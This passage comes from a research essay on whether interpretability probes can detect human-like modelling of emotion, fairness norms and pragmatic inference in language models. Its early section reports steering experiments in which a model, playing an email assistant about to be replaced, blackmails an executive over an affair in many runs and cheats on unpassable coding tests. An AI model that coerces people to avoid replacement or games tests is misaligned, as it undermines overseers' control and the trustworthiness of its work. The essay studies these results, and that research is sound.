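1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two activities started with equal scores and one then gained 212 points, the model would choose it about 77% of the time. If that activity instead lost 303 points, the model would choose it about 15% of the time.

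This is strong evidence that the directions affect choice, but not that incidental emotion does. The researchers steered on the description of the option itself, which probably made the activity seem more or less pleasant, and a rational agent also prefers activities it expects to be pleasant. To make the emotion incidental, a researcher would have to steer on unrelated text before the question, not on the options.

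An experiment on blackmail comes closer. An early version of the model played an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Moderate steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and equally strong steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. The facts were the same in every run, and the steering applied throughout instead of favouring one option. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so a single scale from bad to good can't explain the results.

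Steering toward anger had the least rational effect. Weak steering increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. An agent trying to avoid replacement wouldn't do that, although one that had come to prefer revenge might. Strong steering in any direction can also disrupt planning, so it would help to compare the anger vector with random vectors of the same size.

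The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. Some transcripts showed no sign of desperation, so a probe might reveal an emotional influence that a reader would miss. In both experiments, desperation is a natural response to the problem the model faces, so neither tests what happens when the emotion comes from somewhere else.

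### How long an emotion lasts

For Mara's fright to affect the coin flip, the network has to connect two separate parts of the text. The emotion directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current and upcoming words, rather than a continuous record of anyone's mood. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood of a suitable reply. Readings at the end of the message were almost uncorrelated with readings just before the reply (r = 0.11). The same directions also represent emotions for any speaker or character, so a reading alone doesn't identify whose emotion it is.

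The researchers trained a probe to track a speaker's lasting emotional state, using dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings contained little emotion. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

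Even without a continuous signal, a language model can use attention to retrieve an emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant. In one experiment, a user said that a marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The model's later layers still differed between the two versions during the party description, most of all near its start, and the difference was pronounced again just before the model's reply.

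A probe for incidental emotion should therefore read the activations at the point where the network predicts the choice. A low reading halfway through the description of the coin flip would be weak evidence that the dog had no effect on the network's prediction.

### Emotion directions across languages and datasets

Sofroniew and colleagues studied one model and built their directions from stories it had written. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested whether emotion directions carry over from artificial text to human writing. They derived directions from neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, then compared them with directions from eight collections of human writing in English and five other languages. The collections included tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

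In versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, the average direction for an emotion was much the same in artificial and human writing. Cosine similarities averaged 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the model, and were about as high in the other languages as in English. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain this, so the models probably represent something close to the concept of each emotion.

But linear probes trained on the artificial sentences identified the emotion in human writing only 39% to 47% of the time, which is above chance but still wrong for most passages. An average direction can be stable even if individual passages vary widely around it. This matters for a human signature because the researcher has to know whether a particular text led the network to represent Mara as frightened.

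Reichman and colleagues also trained a steering module to change which emotion a model recognised in a passage. Steering raised the share of passages given the chosen label from about 10% to between 79% and 91%. But the researchers had trained the module to make the model favour the word for that emotion, so the result shows that steering can control the label, not that the direction affects the model's predictions about what a frightened or angry person will do.

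### Reported feelings and actual gambles

A model's statements about feelings can also predict its choices poorly. Before the gambles described earlier, Marks and Vollberg asked models how they would feel about winning or losing various sums, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When a model rated each sum in a separate prompt, its ratings rose steeply for small amounts and then flattened, like the value curve of prospect theory but far more extreme. The ratings followed a power of the amount, with an exponent between about 0.16 and 0.20 for the two models studied most closely. With an exponent of 0.2, a model would rate winning £10 only about 1.6 times as high as winning £1.

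Most of the models also rated gains as more intense than equal losses, which is the reverse of loss aversion. For sums of £6 to £12, Gemini 3 Flash put gains at the top of the scale but losses only about halfway to the bottom. People in a similar experiment rated the two about equally. A base model, which had no assistant training, showed the same asymmetry, so a chatbot's cheerful manner can't fully explain it. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have learned it from human language, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones.

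When the two main models rated all the sums in a single prompt, the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. The preference for gains disappeared in one model and turned into a slight emphasis on losses in the other. In most conditions, a formula based on a model's reported feelings predicted its gambling choices no better than one based on money. Kimi-k2.5 was a partial exception when it could see its earlier answers, but a separate prospect-theory formula for each simulated participant still predicted its choices better.

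Although these experiments involved no probes and the models answered for themselves instead of predicting other people, the results suggest a risk in using such ratings as labels. A probe trained on the ratings might learn a scale on which gains matter more than losses, and the scale could change with the number of items in the prompt. Labeling texts by the situation and the choice that should follow from it would be safer.

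### Steering emotion before an unrelated gamble

Tak and colleagues come closest to testing emotion-driven choice itself. They induced emotions in Qwen3-4B either by telling it to act as if it felt them or by steering its activations. The model then chose between a sure amount and a chance of a larger one. The emotion was incidental, meaning that nothing in the gamble had caused it.

With no emotion induced, the model almost always took whichever option had the higher expected value. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it hardly ever gambled, however good the odds. When the prompt told it to be angry, it gambled more, even when the sure amount was worth more. Steering shifted its choices in the same directions but by less, and the model still responded to the odds.

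The written reasoning also differed between the two methods. When instructed to be afraid, the model wrote calmly about how a frightened person ought to choose, whereas its reasoning after steering sounded frightened. Tak and colleagues compare the instructed reasoning to applying a theory of how emotions work and the steered reasoning to simulating an emotion.

The exaggerated response to the prompt fits the idea that the model has learned a popular theory of emotion. Marini's review found that fear has only a small effect in people, much weaker than a refusal to gamble at all. Tak and colleagues cite that review to support a human link between anger and risk-taking, but it found no average effect of anger. The steered model's bolder choices therefore match Lerner and Keltner's result better than they match the evidence as a whole.

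Other tasks gave mixed results. In people, sadness can reduce the usual reluctance to bet when the odds are unknown. Steering the model towards sadness also reduced this reluctance, but a prompt about sadness had the opposite effect. Angry people give less to welfare recipients, whereas steering towards anger made the model give more. Neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much the model relied on stereotypes. Steering along a direction labelled "anger" therefore doesn't reproduce all the effects that psychologists associate with anger.

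Even the result for fear has a simpler explanation. The fear direction might represent danger in general, which would make any agent more cautious. To test this, a researcher could build a second direction from unemotional texts about danger, such as engineering reports on weak bridges. If both directions had the same effect on gambling, the experiment would show little about human fear.

### The dispute over functional emotions

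Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would, and that internal representations of emotion concepts cause the behaviour. They do not claim that it feels anything. They also note that Claude has no body, that its emotion directions apply equally to any character, and that human moods usually last longer than the readings they found.

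In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even the word "functional" goes too far. One of their objections comes from neuroscience. A large review of brain-imaging studies found no consistent and specific pattern of active regions for each emotion, and later research suggests that the same emotion can look different in different people and situations. They write that a fear direction that is the same everywhere "looks more like a learned semantic representation than a flexible emotional process".

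This objection is reasonable but may exaggerate the contrast. The fear direction is an average over many stories, and individual cases can vary widely around it. Reichman and colleagues found both the stable average and the variation. They also found emotional information spread across most of the neurons in Llama, which seems compatible with the absence of a dedicated brain region for each emotion. Still, none of this shows that the model assembles an emotion afresh in each situation, as Goldenberg and Gross believe people do.

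Goldenberg and Gross also object that emotions reorganise how a person thinks. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes persist for a while. They see nothing like this in Claude, because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure.

I would put less weight on that last point if the structure were all that mattered.

 

A model has a fixed number of layers, but what it attends to depends on its activations, so an emotion direction could in principle narrow its attention. A model that reasons in writing can also write more or less before it decides. Researchers could measure both effects while steering the model towards fear. Until they do, this objection rests more on a missing experiment than on a negative result.

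Zare takes a middle position by applying four standards that philosophers have proposed for representations in language models. The evidence is strongest that the model uses its emotion representations, since steering them changes its behaviour. The evidence is weaker that they stay the same when a text is reworded, or that one method of reading them works across subjects. The fourth standard, accuracy, does not directly apply, because an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false. The question about rewording is the easiest to settle, and any emotion probe should be tested on it.

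### Why a concept learned from text still counts

The main objection to functional emotions matters little for detecting human modelling. Suppose Goldenberg and Gross are right that the directions are only concepts learned from text. People wrote most of that text, and much of it describes how people feel and what they do next. A network that has learned the concept of guilt from it has learned something about humans, whether or not anything in the network works like guilt. Similarly, a doctor who has never had a migraine can predict that a patient with one will want to lie down in a dark room.

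Sofroniew and colleagues give a plausible reason for a network to learn such concepts. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so representing the anger helps a network predict the message. Their comparison of Claude with its base model supports this explanation. Just before a reply, the two models' emotion readings had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Training as an assistant shifted the readings toward gloomier, less excitable emotions, but most of the pattern was already present in the base model.

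Positive readings for pleasantness, urgency and danger carry a high risk of false positives, while readings for guilt, shame or indignation carry less. A network trained only by playing a board game against itself may well represent whether it is winning and how serious a threat is, and a probe for "happy" or "afraid" could respond to either. The same network has no obvious way to learn about guilt over a forgotten birthday.

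Finding a concept in a network is also weaker evidence than finding a prediction that uses it. A researcher could test for such a prediction with three texts about a woman named Mara. A dog chases her in the first, a driver splashes her on purpose in the second, and her walk to work is uneventful in the third. Each text ends with her choosing between $10 and a coin flip next month that could win her $25. The rational-agent baseline predicts the same choice in all three. A network that represented only unpleasantness would predict the same change after the dog and the driver, whereas one that had learned the popular theory of emotion would predict that she is more cautious after the dog and bolder after the driver.

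Another version could mention that Mara knows she is still jumpy because of the dog. Tak and colleagues note that emotions affect people's decisions more when the source of the emotion is not obvious, so this detail should weaken the predicted effect. A general link between danger and caution would not predict this weakening. The researcher could also steer the network towards fear only on the sentence about the dog and check whether the prediction about the coin flip changes. Finally, the researcher could replace Mara with a delivery robot. If the network predicts that the robot will avoid the coin flip after escaping the dog, it may have learned a general link between danger and caution, or it may be treating the robot as a person.

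## Social norms and fairness

A social norm depends on what people believe about each other, whereas loss aversion, impatience and fear concern one person's own choices. For example, a traveller normally joins the back of a bakery queue even if nobody would stop her pushing in and she will never see the town again. Norms are attractive targets for a probe because their content is often arbitrary, so a network could hardly work it out without data about people. But norms vary between cultures and no single formula describes them, and so far researchers have decoded generosity and moral language more convincingly.

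### What makes a rule a norm

According to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a pattern of behavior that people prefer to follow if they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think they ought to (a normative expectation). If only the empirical expectation matters, the pattern is a descriptive norm, such as a fashion.

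On this definition, the traveller would probably push in too if everybody else did, or if she learned that people in this town didn't mind. A moral conviction depends less on what other people do or accept, since somebody who thinks stealing is wrong doesn't usually start stealing because the neighbours do.

A rational-agent model can easily represent someone who follows rules for strategic reasons. Suppose a train ticket costs £3, the fine for travelling without one is £60, and there is a 10% chance of an inspection. A selfish passenger buys the ticket because the expected fine is £6. If the railway removes its inspectors, the selfish passenger stops paying, but a norm-follower keeps paying as long as she expects other passengers to pay and to think that she should too.

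*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) instead calls a behaviour normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. This definition covers many real norms, but a selfish agent also has reason to avoid sanctions, so Bicchieri's conditions give a stricter test. Expected utility theory could still accommodate an agent who meets those conditions by giving the agent a preference for doing what others expect. But the theory gives no reason to predict that preference in advance, or which rules it applies to.

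### A formula for fairness

Fairness is the norm with the best-known formula. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes. If a person receives x and somebody else receives y, her utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where α measures how much she dislikes having less than the other person and β how much she dislikes having more. A purely selfish agent has an α and β of zero.

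In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10 and keeps 8. Accepting gives the responder

U = 2 − α · (8 − 2) = 2 − 6α

and refusing gives her 0, so she refuses if α exceeds 1/3. By the same calculation, she refuses an offer of 1 if α exceeds 1/8, and an offer of 3 if it exceeds 3/4. A selfish responder accepts all of these offers, because any money is better than none.

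In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder accepts an offer of 2 out of 10 because 2 is better than nothing. An altruist also accepts, since refusing would cost her 2 and the proposer 8. Because neither selfishness nor kindness explains refusal, it is a better target for a probe than generosity.

In the dictator game, one player simply decides how much of the money to give away. The recipient has no say, so, as *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) points out, a gift can't be strategic. If the dictator gives g out of 10, up to half, her utility is

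U = (10 − g) − β · (10 − 2g) = 10 · (1 − β) + (2β − 1) · g

which rises with g only if β is above 1/2. The formula therefore predicts that people give either half or nothing. It never predicts a gift of more than half, because that would cost the dictator money and also leave her behind.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to language models. It estimates α from the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time. For example, a model that refuses 2 out of 10 but accepts 3 has an α between 1/3 and 3/4. It estimates β from the average offer in the ultimatum game. This estimate is less reliable because a selfish proposer will also offer a lot if they expect responders to refuse low offers.

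### Offers, refusals and punishment in people

In ultimatum games in industrial societies, proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found much more variation in 15 small-scale societies. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who hardly ever refused a low offer, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half and some responders refused these offers, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver.

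Different values of α could explain why some societies refuse low offers more often than others, but not why anyone refuses a high one. An offer of 7 out of 10 is worth 7 − 4β to the responder, so she would refuse it only if β were above 1.75. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1, since a person with a higher β would throw away her own money to avoid being ahead.

The formula also fits the dictator game imperfectly. People give away about 28% on average, according to a review cited in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Under the formula, that average would require 56% of people to give half and the rest to give nothing, but many people give something in between.

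People will pay to punish unfairness towards a stranger. In an experiment by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, observers of a dictator game could spend their own money to reduce the dictator's earnings, and about 60% of them punished dictators who gave less than half. Henrich and colleagues later studied 15 populations and found some willingness to pay for punishment in all of them, though its extent varied widely.

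Selfish agents can also learn to refuse low offers if they meet the same partner repeatedly. Suppose that refusing an offer of 2 today raises every later offer from 2 to 4. The agent loses 2 now and gains 2 in each later round. With a discount factor of δ, the later gains are worth 2δ / (1 − δ), which is more than 2 if δ is above 0.5. Artificial agents that bargain with each other every day could therefore learn to refuse low offers without any human data, so probe texts should describe anonymous strangers who play only once.

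### Generosity inside language models

Language models often divide money more evenly than people do. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of open models in dictator-style games and found that most favoured equal splits. The fitted Fehr-Schmidt parameters implied a stronger dislike of inequality than experiments usually find in people. The models became more selfish when the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange, but this is consistent with a fairness norm, because people don't expect strangers to share the proceeds of a currency exchange either. A bigger problem is that some models referred to the economics literature in their written reasoning, so an even split might reflect what a model has read about these experiments, or its training to give agreeable answers.

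Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of such splits inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker and kept the rest of the prompt the same. It gave away 49.1% of its money when described as generous, 22.1% when described as selfish and 46.4% with no description. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find 2,048 features that consistently differed between the generous and selfish prompts across several rewordings.

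They sorted some of these features by whether they were more active in multi-step reasoning or in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is favourable. Copying the reasoning features from the selfish version into the generous one lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Copying the quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and copying a random set of the unsorted features lowered it by 0.6 points. Features that promoted strategic words, such as "zero" and "equal", also had a large effect, but features that promoted emotional words, such as "hate" and "fun", had little. Approving and disapproving words are therefore a poor explanation of the result.

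The ultimatum game helps separate fairness from generosity. Steering the model in the generous direction raised both its offers and the smallest offer it would accept. A merely generous responder would accept lower offers, so the direction seems to represent something like a standard of equal division.

The steering direction might also just pull answers towards the number 50. Steering barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, but answers may be harder to shift when a puzzle has a correct one. Another of the researchers' games offers a better check, because the recipient gets four times whatever the dictator gives. A gift of 20 out of 100 therefore leaves both players with 80. A direction for equal outcomes should pull gifts towards 20, while a direction for "half" should pull them towards 50. Zhang and colleagues report that steering raised gifts in this game too, but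 this supports the equal-outcomes reading only if the gifts stopped near 20.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) found a direction in Qwen 2.5-7B that looks more like plain generosity. They built it from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas when instructed to be altruistic or self-interested. In the dictator game, the model gave away $15 out of $100 without steering and up to $55 on average with it. A dislike of inequality can't explain an average above $50, which would be an equal split.

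Their results also show why a researcher shouldn't label texts by how kind they sound. In one game, the model had caused another player to lose $100 and could pay compensation. Strong steering tripled the altruism ratings a second model gave its answers, but raised its payments by only 50%. Steering with a separate direction for forgiveness made the model write more about rebuilding trust but send less money to a partner who had betrayed it.

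Sun and Zhang built another direction for how altruistic the model expects other players to be. It changed the model's predictions about others more than the original altruism direction did, so the two are at least partly distinct. Expecting others to behave a certain way is close to what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, but the experiment did not cover what the other players thought people ought to do.

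In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B's responses to ultimatum offers, labelling accepted offers "high altruism" and refused offers "low altruism". They report 82% accuracy on held-out trials of their preference tasks. But a selfish responder also accepts every offer, so these labels can't separate altruism from selfishness. The model usually accepted offers above about 30 tokens out of 100, so the probe could also be accurate by detecting the size of the offer.

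Fan and colleagues used this direction to steer toward acceptance thresholds between 30 and 60 tokens. A responder with a threshold of 60 would refuse an even split, which neither selfishness nor the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts. The direction may represent little more than a readiness to accept or refuse offers.

Generosity seems fairly separate from caution, since steering for risk barely changed dictator-game giving in Leng and Nguyen's work. In *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, Ma (2025) steered a model's giving with directions for variables such as gender and framing, but warns that a direction can reliably change a model's choices without matching how people behave.

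### Moral judgement and moral words

Probes for moral judgement can easily detect moral vocabulary instead of a norm. The design in *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) partly addresses this problem. Shi asked three models whether various actions were acceptable. Some questions mentioned a social rule and others mentioned the outcomes, and each group contained both acceptable and unacceptable actions. One direction in the activations separated the two kinds of question, another separated acceptable from unacceptable actions, and the readings along the two directions were almost uncorrelated. A model can therefore represent the mention of a rule separately from approval.

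The question-type probe was perfect on test questions that used the same templates as its training data. On 32 questions with new wordings, it got 19 right (59.4%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. A simple keyword detector scored 75%. So the probe may have learned little beyond the templates. Even a perfect version would detect only that a question mentions a rule, not whether the model expects anyone to follow it.

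Other researchers have used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each of these five from short scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven base models, every direction separated the relevant posts from the rest, though some only slightly better than chance. Steering along these directions also changed answers to a moral questionnaire, and the change was roughly proportional to steering strength in 68 of 70 cases (14 models, five foundations each).

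To isolate morality, Yu and colleagues compared moral violations with breaches of convention, which people find inappropriate but not immoral. This is sensible for their purpose, but a probe for arbitrary norms should detect the breaches of convention that they used as a baseline. A researcher studying such norms could instead compare breaches of convention with behaviour that is equally odd but breaks no rule.

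Emotional language could also explain these directions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six foundations, the five above and liberty, on sentences matched with neutral ones. The six directions were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the overlap reflects a general sense of morality or only that sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones.

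Models also seem to exaggerate how people enforce norms. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares human and model expectations of how observers react when somebody breaks a norm. The models predicted more punishment and intervention than people did, although in most situations the most common human response is to do nothing. Their predictions also omitted the shame and guilt that a violator's relatives may feel. Perhaps the models overpredict intervention because people write more about confrontations than about cases where nobody reacts. A probe trained on the models' own predictions would learn the same exaggeration, so the labels should come from human data.

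The third-party punishment game would allow a more exact comparison, because a researcher can measure how much the observer pays to punish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) adapted the game for language models.

### Testing for both expectations

None of these experiments varied both of Bicchieri's expectations. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes close by asking models three questions about an observer who could report someone: whether reporting is right, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would report. A test for a norm would also need to include the question of whether other people think reporting is right, because a normative expectation concerns their opinion rather than the model's.

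Ordinary text makes it hard to separate expectations about what others do from beliefs about what others find appropriate. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) shows how the first can track the second, because people act on the norms they perceive. A probe trained on everyday stories could therefore detect either one.

Specially written texts could vary them independently. Suppose Mara, the bicycle owner, takes the last of the coffee on her final day at a job. She is alone in the building, and nobody will know whether she makes a fresh pot. The texts vary whether her colleagues normally make one and whether they think people should. A selfish agent would leave without making coffee in every version. The table shows when three other accounts predict that she will make a fresh pot.

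| What colleagues do | What colleagues think | Imitation | Response to approval alone | Social norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a fresh pot | People should | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make a fresh pot | It doesn't matter | Yes | No | No |
| Leave it empty | People should | No | Yes | No |
| Leave it empty | It doesn't matter | No | No | No |

Real people don't fit this account so neatly. Researchers can look for an extra rise in the predicted chance of making coffee when both expectations hold, beyond the sum of their separate effects. Steering could then test whether the model uses the combination. If a researcher weakens only the representation of approval in the text where colleagues both make coffee and approve of it, the model should assign a lower probability to Mara making a fresh pot.

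### Arbitrary rules and different cultures

Even this pattern might not be unique to humans, since a group of artificial agents trained together could learn to follow a convention only when the others do and to punish anyone who doesn't. The content of human norms is better evidence. *A theory of appropriateness* gives the example of how close to stand in conversation, a norm that people follow but find hard to put into words. A network trained only on physics or on games against itself has no obvious way to learn that distance, or that strangers on an empty bus sit apart. A probe that detects such rules should therefore produce few false positives.

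Most norms don't yield the graded predictions that a good probe target needs. The Fehr-Schmidt formula implies how refusals should change with the size of an offer, but queueing has no equivalent formula, and politeness involves a different trade-off, between being informative and being kind. A researcher would need to test many norms separately, often with only yes-or-no predictions.

Cultural variation also makes labelling harder. Yu and colleagues note that English-language training data can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A probe trained on American judgements could miss norms in a network that learned about people elsewhere, so a negative result would be weak evidence about whether the network models humans.

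But the same variation can provide a test. A researcher could write two texts in which a responder receives an anonymous offer of 2 out of 10, one set in Chicago and the other in a Machiguenga village. The rational-agent baseline predicts that both responders accept, whereas Henrich and colleagues' results suggest that the one in Chicago is much more likely to refuse. A network that predicts this difference has learned something about particular groups of people, but it may have learned it from a summary of the research. The texts should therefore disguise the game, for example as two strangers dividing a day's catch.

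A probe for norms also has to distinguish forbidden behaviour from rare behaviour, because people break many norms only occasionally. The test texts could describe common acts that people disapprove of, such as driving slightly over the speed limit, and rare acts that break no rule, such as walking backwards up a hill alone. If the probe groups speeding with pushing into a queue, and walking backwards with ordinary walking, it is detecting more than rarity.

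## Pragmatic language use

When a teacher says that some of her students passed an exam, most listeners conclude that some failed, although the statement would also be true if everyone had passed. Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get from a speaker's words to what the speaker means. People often mean more than they say, so learning to make pragmatic inferences should help a network predict human writing. But the inference from "some" to "not all" is a poor human signature, because the best-known theory derives it from the assumption that the speaker is rational, and rationality is not specific to humans. Politeness, irony and the variation in the strength of such inferences are better candidates, though there is still little evidence from inside networks.

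### From "some" to "not all"

The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) explains his theory that listeners assume speakers cooperate, which includes being truthful and informative. Suppose a teacher says that some of her students passed. If she knew that all of them had passed, saying "all" would have been more informative and taken no extra effort. Because she said "some", her listeners infer that not all of them passed.

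Unlike literal meaning, an implicature can be cancelled without contradiction. "Some of them passed" implies that not all did, but a teacher can consistently add, "In fact, they all did." The implicature also depends on what the speaker knows. If the teacher has marked only half the exams, "some passed" no longer suggests that anyone failed. A probe that detects the implicature, and not just the word "some", should respond to both the cancellation and the change in what the teacher knows.

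Other implicatures depend entirely on the situation. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", which means "no" only as a reply to that question.

### How a rational speaker produces the inference

The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns Grice's explanation into probabilities. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, build on it, and its basic form has three steps. A literal listener hears an utterance u and rules out every world w in which u is false:

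L₀(w | u) ∝ [u is true in w] · P(w)

The bracket is 1 if u is true in w and 0 otherwise. A speaker who knows w then favours utterances that would lead this listener to the right world:

S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α · log L₀(w | u))

Finally, a pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to work back from the speaker's choice:

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

The speaker's formula is the noisy-rational choice rule from the baseline, with informing the listener as the utility and α in place of β.

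Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one in which some but not all students passed and one in which all did. The speaker can say only "some" or "all", and α is 1. "Some" is true in both worlds, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 1/2. If not all students passed, "all" is false and the speaker has to say "some". If all of them passed, "some" has a weight of 1/2 and "all" a weight of 1, so the speaker says "some" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore calculates

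L₁(not all | some) = (1 · 1/2) / (1 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1/2) = 3/4

Literal meaning alone gives a probability of 1/2, so the implicature accounts for the rest. For other values of α, the probability is (2^α + 1) / (2^α + 2), which is 5/6 when α is 2 and about 94% when α is 4.

This calculation needs only a speaker who wants to inform, a listener who knows that, and a shared language, so it isn't specific to people. Artificial agents that learned to coordinate by sending each other short messages might well learn the same inference, so a probe for it could produce false positives.

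Language models may also treat pragmatics as a case of general reasoning about minds. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 48 models on 16 sets of pragmatics questions and 22 sets of questions about what characters believe, want or know. Accuracy on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.68 across models, and a model's accuracy on questions about minds predicted its pragmatic accuracy better than its general language ability did. The researchers also looked for units in the models that respond more to stories about mental states than to matched control stories. They call the evidence for a shared mechanism suggestive. If the mechanism is shared, a probe for implicature may detect much the same thing as a probe for beliefs and goals, and networks can learn about beliefs and goals from synthetic agents.

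### What the rational speaker leaves out

People's answers vary from one pair of words to another, which linguists call scalar diversity, but the simple model gives the same answer for every pair. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) sorts 121 pairs from four earlier studies into five grades. The top grade includes "cheap", which strongly suggests "not free", and the bottom grade includes "pretty", which hardly suggests "not beautiful".

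A rational listener would show some scalar diversity too. If the teacher's listener was already 90% sure that everybody had passed, hearing "some" would leave the probability of "not all" at about 19% instead of 75%. The listener may also doubt that the speaker considered the stronger word. If there is only a 50% chance that the speaker thought of "all", and the speaker otherwise says "some" whatever happened, the probability falls from 75% to 60%. But which stronger words come to mind depends on the people who speak a language, and can't be worked out from general reasoning about communication. A probe for scalar diversity should therefore compare word pairs whose stronger statements are equally plausible in advance.

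Labelling each word pair for such a probe directly from people's responses would be safer than relying on textbook examples. Cho's paper uses "warm" and "hot" as an example of a weak pair, but its own dataset puts them in the second-strongest grade.

Politeness gives the speaker a second goal. In a model by Yoon and colleagues, which Murthy and colleagues apply to language models, the simpler of two speakers balances informing listeners against pleasing them:

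U(u) = φ · log L₀(s | u) + (1 − φ) · E(s | u)

Here s is the number of stars the speaker would honestly give a friend's cake, for example, and E(s | u) is the number a literal listener would expect after hearing u. Suppose cakes are equally likely to deserve one, two or three stars, and the friend's deserves one. "Terrible" is true only of one-star cakes, so its utility is 1 − φ. "Not amazing" is true of one-star and two-star cakes, so its utility is 1.5 · (1 − φ) − 0.69φ, where −0.69 is the logarithm of 1/2. The speaker prefers "not amazing" if φ is below about 0.42.

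The full model adds a second speaker, who also wants to appear to balance honesty and kindness in a particular way. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, people trying to be both informative and kind described bad work with more indirect remarks, such as "not amazing".

This polite speaker still maximises utility, but the rational-agent baseline doesn't predict that anyone will put a baker's feelings ahead of accuracy, or to what extent. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson make a graded prediction that suits a probe. As *CEI* (2026) summarises it, speakers become more indirect as the threat to the listener's self-image and the power difference between speaker and listener increase. Politeness norms vary between cultures, so the texts should specify where the conversation takes place.

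Irony can have a rational account as well. *(RSA)^2* (2025) extends the model to figurative language, and one of its test stories concerns a new student who did poorly on her entrance examination. John tells the principal, "This one is really sharp." The listener has to infer John's meaning m together with his rhetorical strategy r, which may be literal or ironic:

P(m | c, u) = Σᵣ P(m | c, u, r) · P(r | c, u)

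where c is the context. Once irony is one of the options, working out what John means is ordinary inference. But a speaker who only wanted to inform would have little reason to state the opposite of the truth, so the existence of the ironic option is better evidence of human data than the inference is.

Finally, people seem to need extra effort to understand implicatures. Kou and colleagues review experiments with sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is literally true but misleading. Adults who reject it take longer to answer, and they reject it less often under time pressure or while holding something else in memory. Other psychologists dispute that implicatures generally take extra effort. This effort is also the least promising of the four targets, because any system with limited computing power might show a similar effect, and ordinary writing rarely records how long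 somebody took to understand a sentence.

### How models answer

Four recent studies compare language models with people. The studies examine only the models' answers or word probabilities, not their activations, but the results still show which texts and labels would mislead a probe.

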